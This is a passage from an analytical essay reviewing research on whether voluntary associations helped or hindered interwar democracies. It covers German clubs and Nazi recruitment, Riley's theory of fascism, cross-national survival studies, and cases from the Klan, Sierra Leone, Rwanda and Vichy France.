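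Satyanath and colleagues found that towns with many clubs were spread fairly evenly across the country, as were towns with many recruits. Less than 3 percent of the variation that their basic controls left unexplained lay between states, and allowing for similarity within states hardly changed the margin of error. Checking by state could still miss much smaller clusters. However, Bosshart and colleagues found that Nazi membership varied a great deal even within counties, so neighbouring places were probably less alike than one might fear.

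### Whether stable government removed the danger

Satyanath and colleagues also asked whether clubs were equally dangerous everywhere in Germany. Berman had argued that clubs damaged the republic because its political institutions were weak. Some German state governments lasted for years while others kept falling, so the researchers could test a version of her argument within one country.

The researchers combined three figures into an index of each state's stability from 1918 to July 1932: the share of that period its longest-serving government was in office, the share its longest-serving party was in office, and the share its government included at least one party of the "Weimar coalition". The coalition was the alliance of Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre and left-liberals that had founded the republic.

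Anhalt, a small state in central Germany, came first. The Social Democrats governed it for 97 percent of the period, nearly always under Heinrich Deist. Württemberg, in the south-west, came last, with scores of 30, 30 and 39 percent. Prussia was third. Because it contained about half the towns, the researchers analysed it separately and divided the other states into a stable and an unstable half.

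| Where the towns were | Number of towns | Standardized effect of clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable states | 58 | 0.44 |
| Stable states other than Prussia | 48 | −0.02 |
| Prussia | 119 | 0.14 |

The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment was much stronger in the unstable states than in Germany as a whole, and it disappeared in the stable ones. If stability made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one or two times in a hundred (the article gives p-values of 0.008 and 0.017 in different places). The pattern remains when the researchers compare towns only with others in the same state, with an effect of 0.34 in the unstable states and close to zero in the stable ones.

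The results for Prussian towns are compatible with clubs having no effect there, and also with clubs having the same effect as elsewhere. The estimated effect of 0.14 is too small to distinguish from zero, as one would expect if stable government made clubs harmless. But it is also statistically indistinguishable from the 0.27 estimated for the rest of the country taken together. Chance would produce a difference that large about four times in ten.

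The small number of states is a more basic limit. The comparison covers 225 towns, but stability is a feature of states, and Germany had fewer than twenty. Outside Prussia, the study in effect compares two small groups of states that also differed in religion, region and economy. Adding more towns from Württemberg would improve the evidence about Württemberg but not about instability. Some of the study's calculations also treat each state as a single cluster, a method that tends to overstate certainty when there are so few clusters and one contains half the towns.

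The researchers also compared the effect of clubs in large and small towns, Catholic and Protestant towns, towns with many and few workers, and Prussia and the rest of Germany. None of these differences was significant, so stability was the only one of the five divisions with a significant difference. If none of the five really made a difference, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.017 or less is about 8 percent. This is a reason for some caution, though less than if the researchers had tried stability at random, since Berman had given a reason to expect stability to matter twenty years earlier.

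The index may also measure more than stability. A state scored higher if parties loyal to the republic governed it, whether or not they governed well. The researchers show that a state's score was unrelated to its share of votes for the Weimar coalition, so the score does not simply reflect what voters wanted. They attribute some of the difference between states to constitutional rules. In their account, Prussia's parliament could remove a government only by replacing it with another, which kept the democratic coalition in power after it had lost its majority. But which parties governed could still matter more than how long they stayed in power.

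Prussia's interior ministry cracked down on the Nazi stormtroopers and the Communists' fighting league. It often banned both parties' demonstrations, forbade political uniforms in public and kept Hitler from speaking in Prussia for long periods. From 1930 Prussia also forbade its civil servants to belong to the Nazi party. A schoolteacher who chaired the local choir would have risked his job by recruiting for the party there, but perhaps not in another state.

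The researchers suggest that people in stable states had more reason to trust democracy, so a Nazi at the gymnastics club found fewer willing listeners. If this policing explains the weaker link instead, people may have been just as willing to listen, but recruiting them was riskier. Policing could also have strengthened the link, because a party that cannot hold public meetings has more use for private ones. The town data cannot separate these possibilities, since nobody has measured how strictly each state treated the Nazis.

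Stability also did not keep the Nazis out of office. In May 1932 Anhalt, the most stable state in the ranking, got a Nazi head of government after the party came first in a state election. Two months later Papen deposed Prussia's government. Any protection these governments had given against recruitment through clubs ended when they lost power.

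## Comparisons of interwar countries

The German towns were all in the same collapsing republic, so comparing them cannot show whether countries with many associations were more likely to lose their democracies. Comparisons of countries give conflicting answers. The sociologist Dylan Riley argues that fascism in Italy, Spain and Romania depended on active associations. But a statistical study of all the interwar democracies found that those with stronger civil societies were generally more likely to survive.

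### Riley's theory

In *The Civic Foundations of Fascism* (Riley and Gordon-Farleigh, 2024), an interview about his 2010 book of nearly the same name, Riley describes his puzzlement that Italian Fascism was best organised in the north and centre of the country, the same regions where Putnam had found the strongest civic life. Putnam had traced that civic life back to the Middle Ages.

Riley's explanation relies on hegemony, an idea he takes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. A group has hegemony when it persuades other people that what is good for it is also good for them. Riley's example is an American slogan of the 1950s, "What's good for General Motors is good for the country."

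In Riley's account, fascism becomes possible when associations multiply before the dominant classes have achieved hegemony. Newly organised farmers, workers and shopkeepers make demands, but industrialists and landowners have no strong party that could meet some of these demands and unite the country behind a common programme. Many people therefore conclude that parliament does not represent them. The left could offer its own programme, but Riley thinks the Italian socialists risked becoming just another interest group. A fascist party can then claim to speak for the whole nation and recruit from existing organisations.

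The order of events is central to the theory. *Taking the Skinheads Bowling*, an essay on the German findings, quotes Riley's claim that civil society helped fascism "because it preceded, rather than followed" strong political organisations. Riley contrasts Italy with France, where the middle class had promised universal freedom in the revolution of 1789 and socialists could later demand that it keep that promise. Italian socialists could not appeal to such a promise, because the state created by unification in the 1860s had denied most people political rights.

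Riley calls fascism "authoritarian democracy" because fascists appealed to people's wish to be represented while attacking the parliaments that were supposed to represent them. Like Berman, he thinks associations became dangerous where parties were weak, but he focuses mainly on the parties of the propertied classes.

He also rejects Chambers and Kopstein's division of civil society into good and bad, because he thinks it reduces the theory to the claim that democratic organisations lead to democratic organisations. The objection is fair if researchers decide which groups were bad after seeing what the groups did, but weaker if they judge groups by the beliefs their members stated beforehand.

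### Italy, Spain and Romania

Riley's three countries had very different kinds of associations.

| Country | Who mainly built the associations | Riley's name for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The members themselves | Party fascism |
| Spain | Catholic farming interests and big landowners | Traditionalist fascism |
| Romania | The state | Statist fascism |

In Spain, landowners paid for many of the co-operatives and often chaired them. In Romania, liberal politicians studied co-operatives elsewhere in Europe and set up their own. Riley counts organisations founded by the government as part of civil society, although a strict definition would exclude them, because ordinary people still joined and took part. He thinks researchers should ask both how many people belong to associations and how closely the associations are tied to the state or local elites.

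In a review of Riley's book in New Left Review, the historian Robert Paxton describes how Fascism grew quickly in northern Italy, which had a dense network of co-operatives, unions and producers' associations, but was slow to take hold in the south, where little stood between a peasant and the local boss except perhaps the priest. Riley also traces how the Fascist party organised itself in relation to the co-operatives. He argues that people from the socialist co-operative world moved into early Fascism and that the party was built partly from them. In *The Battle Over Civil Society*, a conversation with John Ganz, he adds that fascist parties had branches, secretaries and dues-paying members because they modelled themselves on socialist parties.

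The contrast between regions is weak evidence because the north was also richer and more industrial than the south, and had a much stronger socialist movement. In the Po Valley, landowners who felt threatened by workers' associations responded with fascist leagues and militias. The co-operatives might therefore have contributed to Fascism by frightening landowners, even if none of their members became Fascists. Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues offer some support for this explanation, finding that Italian municipalities where the Socialists gained more votes after the First World War later had more Fascist branches and violence.

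Researchers could compare the membership lists of co-operatives and Fascist branches to test whether the co-operatives supplied recruits or provoked a backlash. Many names should appear on both lists if the co-operatives supplied recruits, whereas a backlash should have drawn mostly people who had never belonged to a co-operative.

In *Democracy and Fascism* (2003), Spencer Wellhofer tested three theories about the rise of Italian Fascism between 1919 and 1921. He found that the evidence contradicted the class theory, was mixed for the civil society theory and supported the rational choice theory, in which people back the party that offers them the most. Wellhofer is more doubtful than Riley about the role of civil society, but his findings don't refute Riley's. He published seven years before Riley's book and did not test its claim that associations became dangerous where the propertied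 classes lacked strong parties. Votes are also a poor measure of early Fascism, because most Fascist candidates in 1921 ran on joint lists with liberals and nationalists.

Paxton thinks Riley has established that fascism needs a society where large numbers of people have recently entered politics. He is less convinced by Riley's argument that the left failed to stop fascism because democrats, without a hegemonic elite, had no common enemy to unite them. Paxton finds this too abstract and points to the split between Communists and Socialists, which divided the left in both Italy and Germany.

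Riley's choice of countries is a more basic problem. According to Paxton, Riley chose Italy, Spain and Romania because older theories could not easily explain why they became authoritarian. But all three lost their democracies, so they cannot show how often countries with fast-growing associations stayed democratic. Riley does discuss Hungary, where he thinks a strong conservative alliance kept fascism weak. Paxton notes that Riley leaves out Scandinavia, where associations were strong and fascism stayed weak even though no conservative group had hegemony.

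It is also debatable whether all three regimes were fascist. *Contra Arendt*, a more recent essay by Riley in New Left Review, describes Italy and Germany as the two countries with "indisputably fascist regimes". Romania fits his theory least well, because its kings could change governments without any help from co-operatives. They repeatedly dismissed governments and appointed new ones, which then arranged elections they were sure to win. The People's Party won 209 seats in 1920, when it was in royal favour, and 11 in 1922, when it was not.

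### A test with all the interwar democracies

*Civil Society, Party Institutionalization, and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Period* (Cornell, Møller and colleagues, 2016) covers every democracy of the period, which avoids the problem of studying only failures. It finds that a vibrant civil society generally helped democracies survive.

*The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) describes the data from this research, which cover 44 separate periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939. A country counted as democratic if voters chose the government in genuinely competitive elections, even if the elections were not entirely fair or speech was not free. Of the 44 periods, 29 were in Europe and former British settler colonies such as Canada, 14 in Latin America and one in Japan. Some countries appear more than once because they lost democracy and regained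 it. Democracy broke down in 27 cases and lasted until 1939 in the other 17.

Nobody has counted the clubs in all of these countries, so the researchers used scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts on each country set questions about its politics, year by year. The project combines their answers statistically to make them comparable across countries and years. The article *Making Embedded Knowledge Transparent* describes the civil society scores, which cover more than 170 states since 1900.

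The 2016 study used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method estimates the risk that a democracy will break down in a given year if it has lasted until then. It accounts for timing, so a democracy that fell after two years counts differently from one that fell after fourteen. Democracies that had not broken down by 1939 count as having lasted at least until then.

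A small difference in yearly risk can lead to a large difference in survival over time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose democracies with weak civil societies had a 10 percent risk of breaking down each year, and those with strong ones had a 5 percent risk. After twenty years, about 12 percent of the first group would have survived, compared with 36 percent of the second. The method converts yearly risks into chances of survival in this way.

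The researchers also tested whether the effect of civil society depended on how well established the political parties were. A typical survival model for this question looks like this:

yearly risk = baseline × exp(a × C + b × P + c × C × P + other factors)

C is the strength of civil society and P is the strength of the parties. If *a* is negative and *c* is zero, a stronger civil society lowers the risk by the same proportion however strong the parties are. If Berman is right, *a* should be positive and *c* negative, so that civil society raises the risk where parties are weak and lowers it where they are strong. The researchers found that civil society lowered the risk and that party strength did not change this effect.

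This is evidence against treating Berman's theory as a general rule, but the test is not very powerful. Detecting that one factor changes the effect of another takes much more data than detecting a simple effect. If the 27 breakdowns were spread evenly over the four combinations of strong or weak civil society and strong or weak parties, each combination would have only about seven.

V-Dem's measure of parties may also fail to capture what Riley means. It is based partly on how many of a country's parties have permanent organisations and local branches. A score that averages over all parties could make Weimar Germany look fairly safe because the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre were well organised, even though the parties of the propertied classes were weak.

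*Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* (2020), a book by the first three researchers on the 2016 study, develops the argument further. It combines civil society and parties into what it calls the associational landscape and treats each as a partial substitute for the other. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because if each lowers the risk separately, a strong civil society can make up for weak parties. But the combined score cannot show how much of the protection came from associations and how much from parties.

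The book's statistical chapter, *Democratic Legacies, the Associational Landscape, and Democratic Survival*, reports that countries with a stronger associational landscape were less likely to lose their democracies, even with several structural and institutional factors held constant. The researchers accept that dense networks of associations may have helped anti-democratic movements in Germany, Austria and Italy. They suggest that these countries were exceptions because Germany and Austria had lost the First World War, many Italians felt cheated of the rewards of victory, and all three countries had powerful landowning nobles and little experience of democracy.

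These reasons are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing which three countries failed to fit, and it is easy to find several things that three countries have in common.

### Old democracies and new ones

The main alternative explanation is that older democracies had both more associations and better chances of survival. Cornell and colleagues sorted the countries of Europe and the former settler colonies by whether they had at least ten years of electoral democracy before the First World War. Twelve did, and all of them kept their democracies. Of the other fifteen, only Czechoslovakia, Finland and Sweden kept theirs. The table also divides these fifteen by Cornell and colleagues' descriptions of their civil societies, which are a cruder measure than the V-Dem scores.

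| Countries | Democracy survived | Democracy broke down |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten years of democracy before the war | 12 | 0 |
| Newer democracies with strong civil societies | 3 (Czechoslovakia, Finland, Sweden) | 3 (Austria, Germany, Italy) |
| Other newer democracies | 0 | 9 |

The twelve old democracies all had vibrant civil societies and none of them failed, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have survived without strong associations. Latin America presents a similar problem, because the countries with the strongest associations, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and Costa Rica, were also the ones with a democratic past.

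The best evidence that associations mattered separately therefore comes from the newer democracies. Three of the six with strong civil societies survived, but none of the others did. If civil society had made no difference, there would still have been about a 1 in 23 chance that all three survivors were among those six. This result is suggestive, but it depends heavily on how researchers classify a few countries. Riley would argue that associations were also developing rapidly in Spain and Romania. Moving those two into the strong group would raise the chance to about 1 in 8.

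This disagreement is partly about what to measure. Riley focuses on how fast associations grew, while the statistical study measures how strong civil society was. Romania could have had few associations compared with Denmark but many more than it had a generation earlier. A model that included both the level and the rate of growth could test Riley's theory more directly.

The three survivors were also less secure than they appear in the table. In Czechoslovakia, anti-democratic movements grew in the German-speaking Sudetenland and in Slovakia. The government partly curbed political rights after Hitler took the Sudetenland in October 1938, several months before German troops occupied Prague. Finland passed anti-communist laws in 1930 and used force to suppress the radical-right Lapua Movement. Finnish democracy survived partly because the state restricted some associations, so its survival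 is hard to credit to civil society as a whole.

Wealth is another possible explanation, since richer countries tended to have more associations and more stable governments. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but there are few poor countries with strong associations, or rich ones with weak associations, to compare. Economic crisis is a less likely explanation. *Economic Crisis and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Years* (Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning 2015) notes that most comparative studies have found no independent effect of crisis on breakdown. Many fragile democracies fell before the Depression, and most old democracies survived it with little trouble.

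### Experts who know how the story ended

The V-Dem experts know which democracies survived. An expert rating how vibrant Danish associations were in 1925 may give them a higher score because Danish democracy lasted. If experts did this often enough, civil society would seem to protect democracy even if it had no effect.

Hindsight cannot account for everything, because Germany, Austria and Italy are known for their vibrant civil societies even though their democracies collapsed. Hindsight could even have raised Germany's score, since historians have written so much about its clubs. Researchers could check the scores against records from the time, such as membership figures for trade unions and co-operatives.

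V-Dem's core civil society index includes questions about whether the government controls which organisations may exist and whether it represses them. A government preparing to abolish democracy may first ban hostile groups, which would lower the score before democracy breaks down. The weaker civil society would then be an early sign of the breakdown rather than its cause. Using the previous year's score would help only if the repression began less than a year before democracy ended.

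Governments can influence associations for decades. *The Authoritarian Foundations of Civic Culture* compares Italy, where the Fascists absorbed associations into their party, with Spain, where Franco left them fairly independent. After the dictatorships ended, Italians took a more active part in politics than Spaniards. A comparison of two countries cannot prove much, but it gives a reason not to use later civic life to judge how strong associations were before a dictatorship.

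### Denmark and its neighbours

Denmark is the clearest example of how associations might have protected a democracy. The Depression hit its industry and farms hard, but extremist parties gained almost nothing. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of Denmark's four main parties agreed on a large package of crisis measures. The Danish Nazi party won 1.9 percent of the vote in 1939 and 2.1 percent in 1943, under German occupation.

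Democracy Digest's *Democratic resilience*, an extract from the 2020 book's conclusion, argues that in countries with strong associations, the established parties kept their voters and convinced farmers and workers that parliament could deal with their problems. A farmer had less reason to turn to the Nazis if he trusted his association and it had influence with a party.

Most of the Danish evidence, however, is about parties. The three researchers describe how party leaders made the agreement of 1933 and how the Conservative leader John Christmas Møller fought his own youth wing after it began to wear uniforms like those of fascist parties. None of this shows what happened in Danish choirs or sports clubs. The evidence fits the view that organised farmers and workers made compromise easier, but leaders with weaker organisations behind them might have made the same choices.

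Paxton argues that powerful Social Democratic parties helped keep fascism weak in Scandinavia and that their success depended mostly on the co-operative movement. He concludes that the outcome may depend on who controls the associations rather than how many there are. But socialists also controlled many co-operatives in the Po Valley, and this did not protect them from armed squads backed by landowners. Danish co-operatives faced no such squads, so control of associations may help only while the state keeps the peace.

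The Scandinavian associations may themselves have had a deeper cause. In *The Foundations for Democracy in Scandinavia*, David Andersen warns that explaining stable democracy by dense associations and established parties is "near-tautological", because both are so closely related to democracy. He therefore looks for causes before 1789.

Andersen argues that wars in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries left the Scandinavian kings with unusually capable officials, who were appointed on merit and controlled local administration. In the eighteenth century these officials carried out land reforms fairly impartially for the time. Peasants who gained land and independence then founded temperance societies, schools and co-operatives, which also served as networks of political opposition. In Prussia, landlords kept control of local government and obstructed reform, and the peasants never became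 a strong liberal force.

If Andersen is right, impartial government helped produce both the associations and the stable democracy. The associations could still have been an essential step between impartial government and democracy, since he thinks the peasant movements successfully pushed for democracy. But a country that founded many clubs without such a government might not become a stable democracy. Andersen compares three Scandinavian countries with France and Prussia, so other differences between these countries might explain the outcome. The peasants' support for democracy was also inconsistent, and some opposed giving the vote to industrial workers or women.

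Democracy was in more danger in Belgium and France. The Rexists, a fascist-inspired Catholic party, did well in the Belgian election of 1936. When their leader, Léon Degrelle, stood in a Brussels by-election the next year, the Catholic Church and all the other parties, including the Communists, backed his opponent, and he lost heavily. The church's support probably mattered a lot because Degrelle was competing for Catholic votes. In France, parties had few strong links to civil society, and the Depression effectively paralysed the government. The 2020 book attributes the survival of French democracy to long habit, so associations were not the only thing that could protect a democracy.

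### How both findings can be true

Riley's claim and the statistical finding conflict less than they seem to. Riley says that fascism needed a strong civil society, which does not mean that a strong civil society usually led to fascism. Of the eighteen countries with an old democracy or a strong civil society, three lost their democracies, compared with all nine of the others.

The kind of breakdown also matters. Italy and Germany were the only countries where the leader of a mass fascist party took office and ended democracy. In Poland a war hero, Józef Piłsudski, seized power in a coup in 1926. In Romania the king was mostly responsible for ending democracy, and in Estonia a right-wing government ended it in 1934 to keep out a rival further to the right. Clubs can supply a mass movement with recruits, but a general planning a coup needs soldiers, and strong unions and farmers' associations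 might deter him. Associations could therefore have made fascist movements stronger while making coups less likely. The statistical study counts all breakdowns together, so it could find that associations protected democracy overall even if they raised the risk of a fascist takeover. Two such takeovers are too few to analyse separately.

The studies also count different organisations. The count of clubs in German towns includes groups such as chess clubs, while V-Dem's definition of civil society focuses on trade unions, professional associations, charities and other groups that pursue shared interests. A place could therefore have many chess clubs but few of the organisations V-Dem focuses on, or the reverse.

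Even if all researchers had counted the same organisations, they could still have reached opposite results. In this invented example, an anti-democratic party in each of two countries does better in towns with many clubs.

| | Vote in towns with few clubs | Vote in towns with many clubs | National vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country where 20% of people live in towns with many clubs | 10% | 12% | 10.4% |
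| Country where 80% of people live in towns with many clubs | 2% | 4% | 3.6% |

Within each country, the party gains two percentage points more in towns with many clubs than in towns with few, but the party is much smaller in the country with more clubs. Something else keeps it small there, possibly a long history of democracy or a well-run state. If so, closing the clubs would shrink the party even further.

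The clubs themselves could also be the cause, through effects that reach the whole country. Suppose local associations form a national federation that persuades the main parties to help farmers through a depression. That help would benefit farmers in every town, including towns with few clubs, so its effect would not appear in a comparison between towns. Germany's trade unions protected the whole republic in a similar way when they helped defeat the coup of 1920. The study of German towns could therefore be right that clubs helped the Nazi party recruit and still miss a benefit that all the towns shared.

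Studies of towns in countries whose democracies survived would help choose between these explanations. If the Rexists grew faster in Belgian towns with more clubs, that would suggest that clubs can help an extremist party even in an established democracy, and that something at the national level stopped the Rexists. If they grew no faster there, Belgium would look more like the stable German states, where Satyanath and colleagues found no link between clubs and Nazi recruitment.

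## Evidence from the Ku Klux Klan, Sierra Leone, Rwanda and France

Membership of a chess club in 1920s Germany was voluntary. Several other studies of groups and politics concern organisations that gave people less choice, such as village meetings under a chief or regiments in a war. Some of these studies have better comparisons than the German one, because participation depended on rain, a lottery or an army timetable. But findings about compulsory meetings may not apply to voluntary groups such as choirs.

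| Group | Who ran it | Could people stay away? | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku Klux Klan lodges, United States, 1920s | Leaders and recruiters who earned money from it | Yes | Counties with more and fewer members, as the Klan rose and fell |
| Village groups, Sierra Leone | Villagers, often under a chief's influence | Not always | Chiefs with more and fewer rivals |
| Saturday work meetings, Rwanda | The state | No | Villages with more and fewer rainy Saturdays |
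| Regiments at Verdun, France, 1916 | The army | No | Regiments under different generals |
| Hindu-Muslim associations, India | Their members | Yes | Similar cities with and without riots |

### A lodge with a sales force

The first Ku Klux Klan terrorised freed slaves after the American Civil War and had stopped operating by the mid-1870s. William Simmons, a Georgia physician who already belonged to six fraternal orders, revived it in 1915 with the rituals and life insurance that such orders usually offered. Fryer and Levitt (2012), in *Hatred and Profits*, asked who joined this second Klan and whether it had any effect. They concluded that it was a social organisation with a very successful sales operation rather than a terrorist one.

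The Klan grew slowly until 1920, when Simmons brought in two publicists. They sent out more than 1,000 recruiters to appeal to whichever prejudice was strongest locally, whether against Catholics, Jews or Black people. A recruiter kept $4 of each new member's $10 joining fee. By 1924 the Klan had between 1.5 and 4 million members. In Indiana, where it was unusually strong, the Klan's own 1925 census counted 162,267 members, or about 18 percent of those eligible to join.

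This fits the amplifier view, because the recruiters offered people a stronger version of what they already believed. But it is a poor guide to how a gymnastics club might have spread Nazism, because the recruiters were paid on commission, unlike a gymnast who praised the party to his friends.

Fryer and Levitt matched names from Klan records to the census and found that members were more likely to be literate than their neighbours and, in some places, more likely to be professionals. Many also belonged to other lodges. In *Pure Americanism*, Ang and Chinoy (2026) assembled about 126,000 names from 30 states and found that the average member's occupation ranked in the 69th percentile for income, and that membership was most common among sheriffs and bailiffs. These findings count against mass-society theory, because Klan members were not isolated people on the margins, though the price of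 joining partly explains their higher status. The first year cost $23.30, or roughly $250 in 2011 dollars, which would have kept out many poor sympathisers.

Fryer and Levitt used the Klan's sudden collapse to measure its political effect. In March 1925 D. C. Stephenson, who led the Indiana Klan, abducted and raped a woman named Oberholtzer, who died soon afterwards. A jury convicted him of murder that November. By 1930 the Klan's national membership had fallen to about 30,000. Prejudice presumably did not disappear that fast, so if the Klan itself had been moving votes, voting in its strongholds should have changed direction when it collapsed.

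In Indiana the Klan backed Republicans. Where its share of adult men was 10 percentage points higher, the Republican vote share rose by about 2.2 points or 2.2 percent more between 1920 and 1924 (the 2011 draft of the article is unclear about which), and then fell back. In Pennsylvania the Republican vote moved in the opposite direction. The Republican vote in Indiana also followed much the same path as in Illinois, where many people shared the Klan's views but few joined it.

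Fryer and Levitt call the effect small, but that is debatable. If the figure is in percentage points, a state where 18 percent of eligible men had joined the Klan would have shifted by about 4 points, enough to decide a close election.

Vote shares are also a poor measure of a group's influence when it works inside a party. In 1924 Stephenson forced many anti-Klan Republicans off the ticket. People who always voted Republican then voted for the Klan's choices, which left the party's share unchanged. The Klan backed eleven of the thirteen representatives Indiana elected to the U.S. House that year, as well as the new governor. Stephenson's tactic resembles Darré's takeover of the German farmers' league.

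However, politicians backed by the Klan did not always obey it. Harcourt (2025) argues in *The Klandidate* that they were not necessarily members and were certainly not puppets. Indiana's legislative record supports this. In 1925 the legislature considered a series of Klan education bills, including one to bar nuns in religious dress from teaching in public schools, but it passed only the bill that required students to study the US Constitution.

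Indiana may not be typical. Ang and Chinoy note that in Oregon, Klan activists helped pass a 1922 law intended to close Catholic schools. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1925. Ang and Chinoy also cite research documenting the Klan's part in hundreds of whippings and dozens of lynchings and murders. Fryer and Levitt found that lynchings did not rise with the Klan, but this cannot show that the Klan was harmless, because they had no systematic count of lesser attacks for those years and relied on lynching records.

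A later revival of the Klan may have had a more lasting political effect. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame sociologist explores enduring influence of Ku Klux Klan* reports that Rory McVeigh and two colleagues found Republican support later grew most in southern counties where the Klan had been active in the 1960s. The researchers could not use a sudden collapse of the Klan as a test, so it is harder to tell whether the Klan changed these counties or chose ones that were already changing.

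The 1920s Klan also shows how fragile a voluntary movement can be. Its recruiters earned money for signing people up but not for keeping them, and most members had joined only a few years before the scandal. The Elks and the Rotary Club recruited in the same period and still exist.

### Chiefs with few rivals

In rural Sierra Leone, people whose chief has fewer rivals take part in more groups and meetings. In *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013) found this while studying whether political competition makes chiefs govern better.

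In 1896 the British made local chiefs the only authority in Sierra Leone's interior. Each of the 149 chiefdoms has a "paramount chief", whom local notables elect for life from a fixed set of one to twelve ruling families. A chief with several rival families risks losing the office to one of them, and so has to keep more people satisfied than a chief from the only ruling family.

The number of ruling families often depended on accidents. In Bagbo chiefdom, a warrior named Boima Jah died in 1884 without a son. The men who followed him founded ruling lines of their own, and Bagbo now has four. Simbaru still has one ruling family because a male heir was always available.

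Acemoglu and colleagues compared chiefdoms within the same district and estimated effects using the logarithm of the number of families. Chiefdoms in the bottom quarter average 1.8 families and those in the top quarter average 7.7, a difference of about 1.45 in the logarithm. The participation figures in the table are this difference multiplied by the study's coefficients.

| Outcome | Change from 1.8 to 7.7 ruling families (percentage points) |
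|---|---|
| Literacy | +7 |
| Work outside farming | +2.3 |
| Moderate or severe anaemia in children under five | −13 |
| Attending a community meeting | −12.5 |
| Membership of a labour gang (young men who sell their work as a group) | −10 |
| Membership of a secret society | −7 |
| Clearing brush from the roadside with neighbours | −12 |

Where families competed more, living conditions were better but participation was lower. Under Putnam's theory, which he based on Italy, the two should have risen together. Acemoglu and colleagues think that powerful chiefs have captured local civil society and use it to watch people and tell them what to do. One paramount chief, asked whether he could influence how people voted in national elections, answered, "if I say left they go left."

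Some of this participation was probably not voluntary. The government had long recognised chiefs' right to demand "communal labour". In 1966 councillors in the Bonthe district complained that their chief had made residents build roads that benefited his own farms, and had locked up those who refused. The district officer warned the councillors never to make such a complaint again, and they had to sign an apology. A survey that counts villagers who clear a road together would record such labour as a sign that the community can cooperate.

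Acemoglu and colleagues reject the alternative explanation that people organised to defend themselves against overbearing chiefs, because villagers in the same chiefdoms also expressed more respect for authority. They suggest that people who depend on a chief for land and favours gain a stake in his power. But people living under a powerful chief may be careful about what they tell an interviewer, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think.

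The number of families could be linked to something else that affects development. That number was unrelated to the tax the British expected from each chiefdom in the 1890s, but chiefdoms with more families were slightly closer to the colonial railway and the main towns. Controlling for geography reduced the estimates for education by only about one percentage point.

The bigger limitation for the question about associations is that Acemoglu and colleagues measured how many people took part but not who controlled the groups. In their account, the chief's power caused both the poverty and the high attendance; they did not find that associations caused poverty. The study is best read as a warning against relying on membership counts. It also gives donors reason to be cautious about funding village committees, as in a well-known experiment in Sierra Leone, because a powerful chief may take control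 of them.

### Rain on Saturdays

Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2020), in *Preparing for genocide*, studied *umuganda*, a state-run programme that required Rwandans to take part in community work and political meetings every Saturday. In the years before 1994, the authorities regularly used it to spread propaganda.

In 1994 about 430,000 Hutu civilians joined soldiers and militiamen in the genocide, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Research investigates how political elites can prepare civilians for genocide*. Together they killed an estimated 800,000 Tutsis and moderate Hutus in a hundred days. Bonnier and colleagues examined whether the Saturday meetings had helped prepare so many civilians to take part.

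Villages with keener officials might have held more meetings and also had more killers, even if the meetings changed nobody's mind. Using rainfall avoids this problem, because rain disrupts outdoor work and officials cannot control it. In the 2015 version of the study, Bonnier and colleagues found that one more rainy Saturday before the genocide lowered civilian participation by 5 percent. If the same ratio held nationwide, one more rainy Saturday everywhere would have meant roughly 20,000 fewer participants.

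This is the effect of a rainy Saturday, not of a cancelled meeting. If rain cancelled only half of the meetings it fell on, the effect of a cancelled meeting would be about twice as large.

Rain can also affect violence by changing harvests and making dirt roads impassable. In a separate study of the genocide, summarised by the American Economic Association, Thorsten Rogall, one of Bonnier's co-authors, found that heavy rain during the hundred days kept militiamen from reaching some places, and that fewer civilians took part in the killing there. A fair test of the meetings therefore has to compare villages with similar total rainfall but different amounts on Saturdays, since the day of the week on which rain falls makes no difference to crops. Even then, a wet Saturday could have kept people away from markets and bars, where they might have heard the same propaganda.

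Local leaders were important to these meetings, so Rwanda offers an unusually direct way to test the amplifier view. If the meetings spread whatever the leaders wanted, rain cancelling a meeting should have reduced violence where the leader supported the killing, and either made no difference or increased violence where the leader opposed it. The 5 percent figure is an average over both kinds of place, so it does not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that any compulsory weekly gathering makes people easier to mobilise.

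Some leaders resisted. Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare in the south and the only Tutsi prefect in the country, kept most of his area fairly calm for nearly two weeks. The government then dismissed him, and mass killing soon followed. This suggests that who was in charge mattered a great deal, but a prefect also gave orders to the police, so the case cannot show that his influence worked through the meetings.

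Unlike members of a German choir, Rwandans who disliked what they heard could not just stop attending the gatherings. The study therefore provides strong evidence that a government can use regular gatherings to prepare people for violence, but little evidence about gatherings that people organise themselves.

### Men who went to war together

Philippe Pétain became a national hero in France for his command at the battle of Verdun in 1916. After Germany defeated France in 1940, the French parliament gave him full powers. He ended the republic and led the Vichy regime, which collaborated with the Nazis. In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2021) asked whether places whose soldiers had served under him at Verdun were more willing to follow him a generation later.

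Cagé and colleagues base their comparison on the French army's deliberately arbitrary rotation of regiments through Verdun. They report that 53 percent of line regiments served there under Pétain. Because regiments drew many of their men from particular areas, the researchers could link each one to its home municipalities. They then looked at declassified intelligence data on 95,314 people.

Municipalities whose regiments had served under Pétain produced 7 percent more collaborators than they otherwise would have. The effect was similar for joining fascist parties, joining the German forces, hunting Jews and members of the Resistance, and collaborating economically. These municipalities had also moved towards right-wing parties between the wars, well before the occupation made it possible to gain from collaborating.

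Cagé and colleagues argue that the veterans of Verdun made the authoritarian values of Pétain, their old commander, respectable and helped to spread them. This resembles the German evidence that a respected neighbour could make the Nazis seem acceptable. But the 7 percent is a figure for whole municipalities, so it doesn't show how the values spread. A veteran could have praised Pétain at a veterans' association, in a café or at dinner with his sons. In August 1940 Vichy merged the veterans' associations into a single Legion under Pétain, so from then on even groups that veterans had founded independently were part of the regime.

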